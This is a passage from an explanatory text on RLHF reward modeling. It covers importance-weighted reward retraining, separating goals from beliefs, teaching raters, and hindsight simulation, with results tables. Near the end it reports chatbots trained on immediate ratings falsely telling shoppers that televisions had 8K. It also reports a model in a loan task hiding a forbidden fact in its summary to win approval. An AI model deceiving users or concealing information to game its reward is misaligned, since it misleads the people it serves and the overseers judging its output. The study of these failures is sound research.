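A reward model can also fail because the new policy writes replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, even when every label is correct and the conversation ends with the reply. As the policy continues to train, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the replies levels off or falls, an effect called overoptimization.

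Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a problem for importance weighting. They periodically retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each pair of replies the weight

w = [π(winner) · π(loser)] / [π₁(winner) · π₁(loser)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ the policy that wrote the replies. If π is twice as likely as π₁ to write the winning reply and three times as likely to write the losing one, the pair counts six times. The method needs no new replies or labels.

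In the experiments, a large reward model labeled the comparisons and evaluated the results in place of people. The table shows how often it scored the trained model's response higher than a reference response.

| Model and task | Standard training (%) | Reweighted, three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
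| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from one run. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, the rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014. They also penalized the model for moving away from the latest policy, rather than from π₁ as in standard RLHF. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three.

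Reweighting can't change which policy's future behavior a rater assumed when labeling a pair. The full probability of a labeled pair includes the probability that a person prefers the winner. Ackermann and colleagues include this term in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, where it cancels, because they assume that people would give the same label whichever policy is in training. That assumption is reasonable when people judge a finished summary. But if raters preferred drug B because they expected poor follow-up, counting their choice six times only increases the reward model's confidence that B is better. In the terms Qiao and colleagues used for step scores, reweighting reduces the prediction error but does not change the gap between Q^β and Q^π.

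### Separating goals from beliefs

The bootstrapped formula offers a more direct remedy because engineers can fit r and V together, then discard V and train only on r. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One had correct beliefs, while the other valued every corner because they thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, despite their different choices.

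However, even on 25 squares, it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was much slower when the researchers gave the future more weight in the choices. It was faster when both segments ended on the same square, because V(end) then cancels. The clinical equivalent would be to compare complete courses of treatment, with the outcomes visible.

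The next table shows when unlimited data would yield a reward that expresses the person's goals, assuming the program has a correct model of the environment.

| People judge by | Engineer assumes partial return | Engineer assumes regret | Engineer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
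| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped formula does at least as well as the others in every row. But the evidence that it works with finite data comes from simulated people who followed the formula exactly, and real people may not.

Fitting V also protects against a form of confounding in preference data. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, action a earns 0 and action a′ earns 0.5. Suppose the comparisons mostly show a leading to a state worth 1 and a′ leading to a state worth −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so people choose a about 82% of the time, and the partial-return formula wrongly gives a the higher reward. The final state influences both which action people see and which segment they prefer, much as severity did in the confounded clinic. Here, though, the records include the final state, so a model with a separate V can correct for it. The model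 can't correct for anything raters act on that is missing from the records, such as private knowledge of what a user wants.

### Teaching people how to judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the formula, rather than changing the formula to fit people. They compared three approaches in the same kind of delivery game. The first showed people each segment's partial return or regret, which is possible only when the reward is already known. The second taught people to work out the figure themselves. The third changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

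| Approach | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging another | Yes | None |
| Changing the question | Small | Small, not statistically significant |

The first approach had about 40 people per group, and the others had only nine or ten. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. People in the untrained group were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

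Changing people's choices didn't always improve the learned reward. Training people toward partial return in the same game made the learned rewards worse, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of fixing the zero point with the formula. Training toward regret in a different game improved the rewards without measurably changing the choices. With groups this small, some of these differences could be due to chance. Wording also had an unintended effect in a version of the game with random teleportation, where a question meant to focus people on expected results moved them significantly toward regret.

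People who judge by partial return ignore what happens afterward, so their labels don't depend on who continues, but those labels can't help choose a first prescription until the outcome is visible. People who judge by regret assume the best continuation, which suits a program that will provide it. In both cases, raters aren't asked to consider what the program in training will actually do. A clinic could tell its raters that the program always adjusts the dose, which would give them reason to prefer drug A.

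### Showing raters the consequences

A chatbot can also influence the future that a rater imagines. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the conversation immediately has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and that prediction depends on what the chatbot said. Training on these ratings therefore rewards false optimism. In symbols, the immediate rating estimates

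E[U | what the person believes after the conversation]

where U is how well things turn out for the person. Their alternative, hindsight simulation, lets the person choose, simulates what happens next, and only then asks for a rating. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the prospects sound better than they are. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

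In the main experiments, a large language model played both the shopper and the simulator. The chatbot saw the true features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their true score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to say that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the ratings were given with hindsight, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that no option had 8K. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant and course advice. In an online study with human participants, hindsight training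 also improved both outcomes and satisfaction. Chatbots given hindsight training only on shopping also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training.

This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward deception, at least when one party knows the facts and the other doesn't. It is weaker evidence about inherited follow-up habits, because the chatbot has nothing left to do after the purchase. In a longer task, the simulation would also have to include the assistant's later actions. The ratings would reflect Q^β again if the old assistant supplied those actions, and would be closer to Q^π if the assistant being trained were simulated instead.

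Simulating the new assistant has its own risk. If the assistant can manipulate the later outcome, a rater who sees that outcome may reward the manipulation. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, approval based on a measured outcome taught a model to hide a forbidden fact in its summary, because a later decision used that fact. Hindsight worked well for televisions because the simulator could check a purchase against a list of true features that the chatbot couldn't alter.
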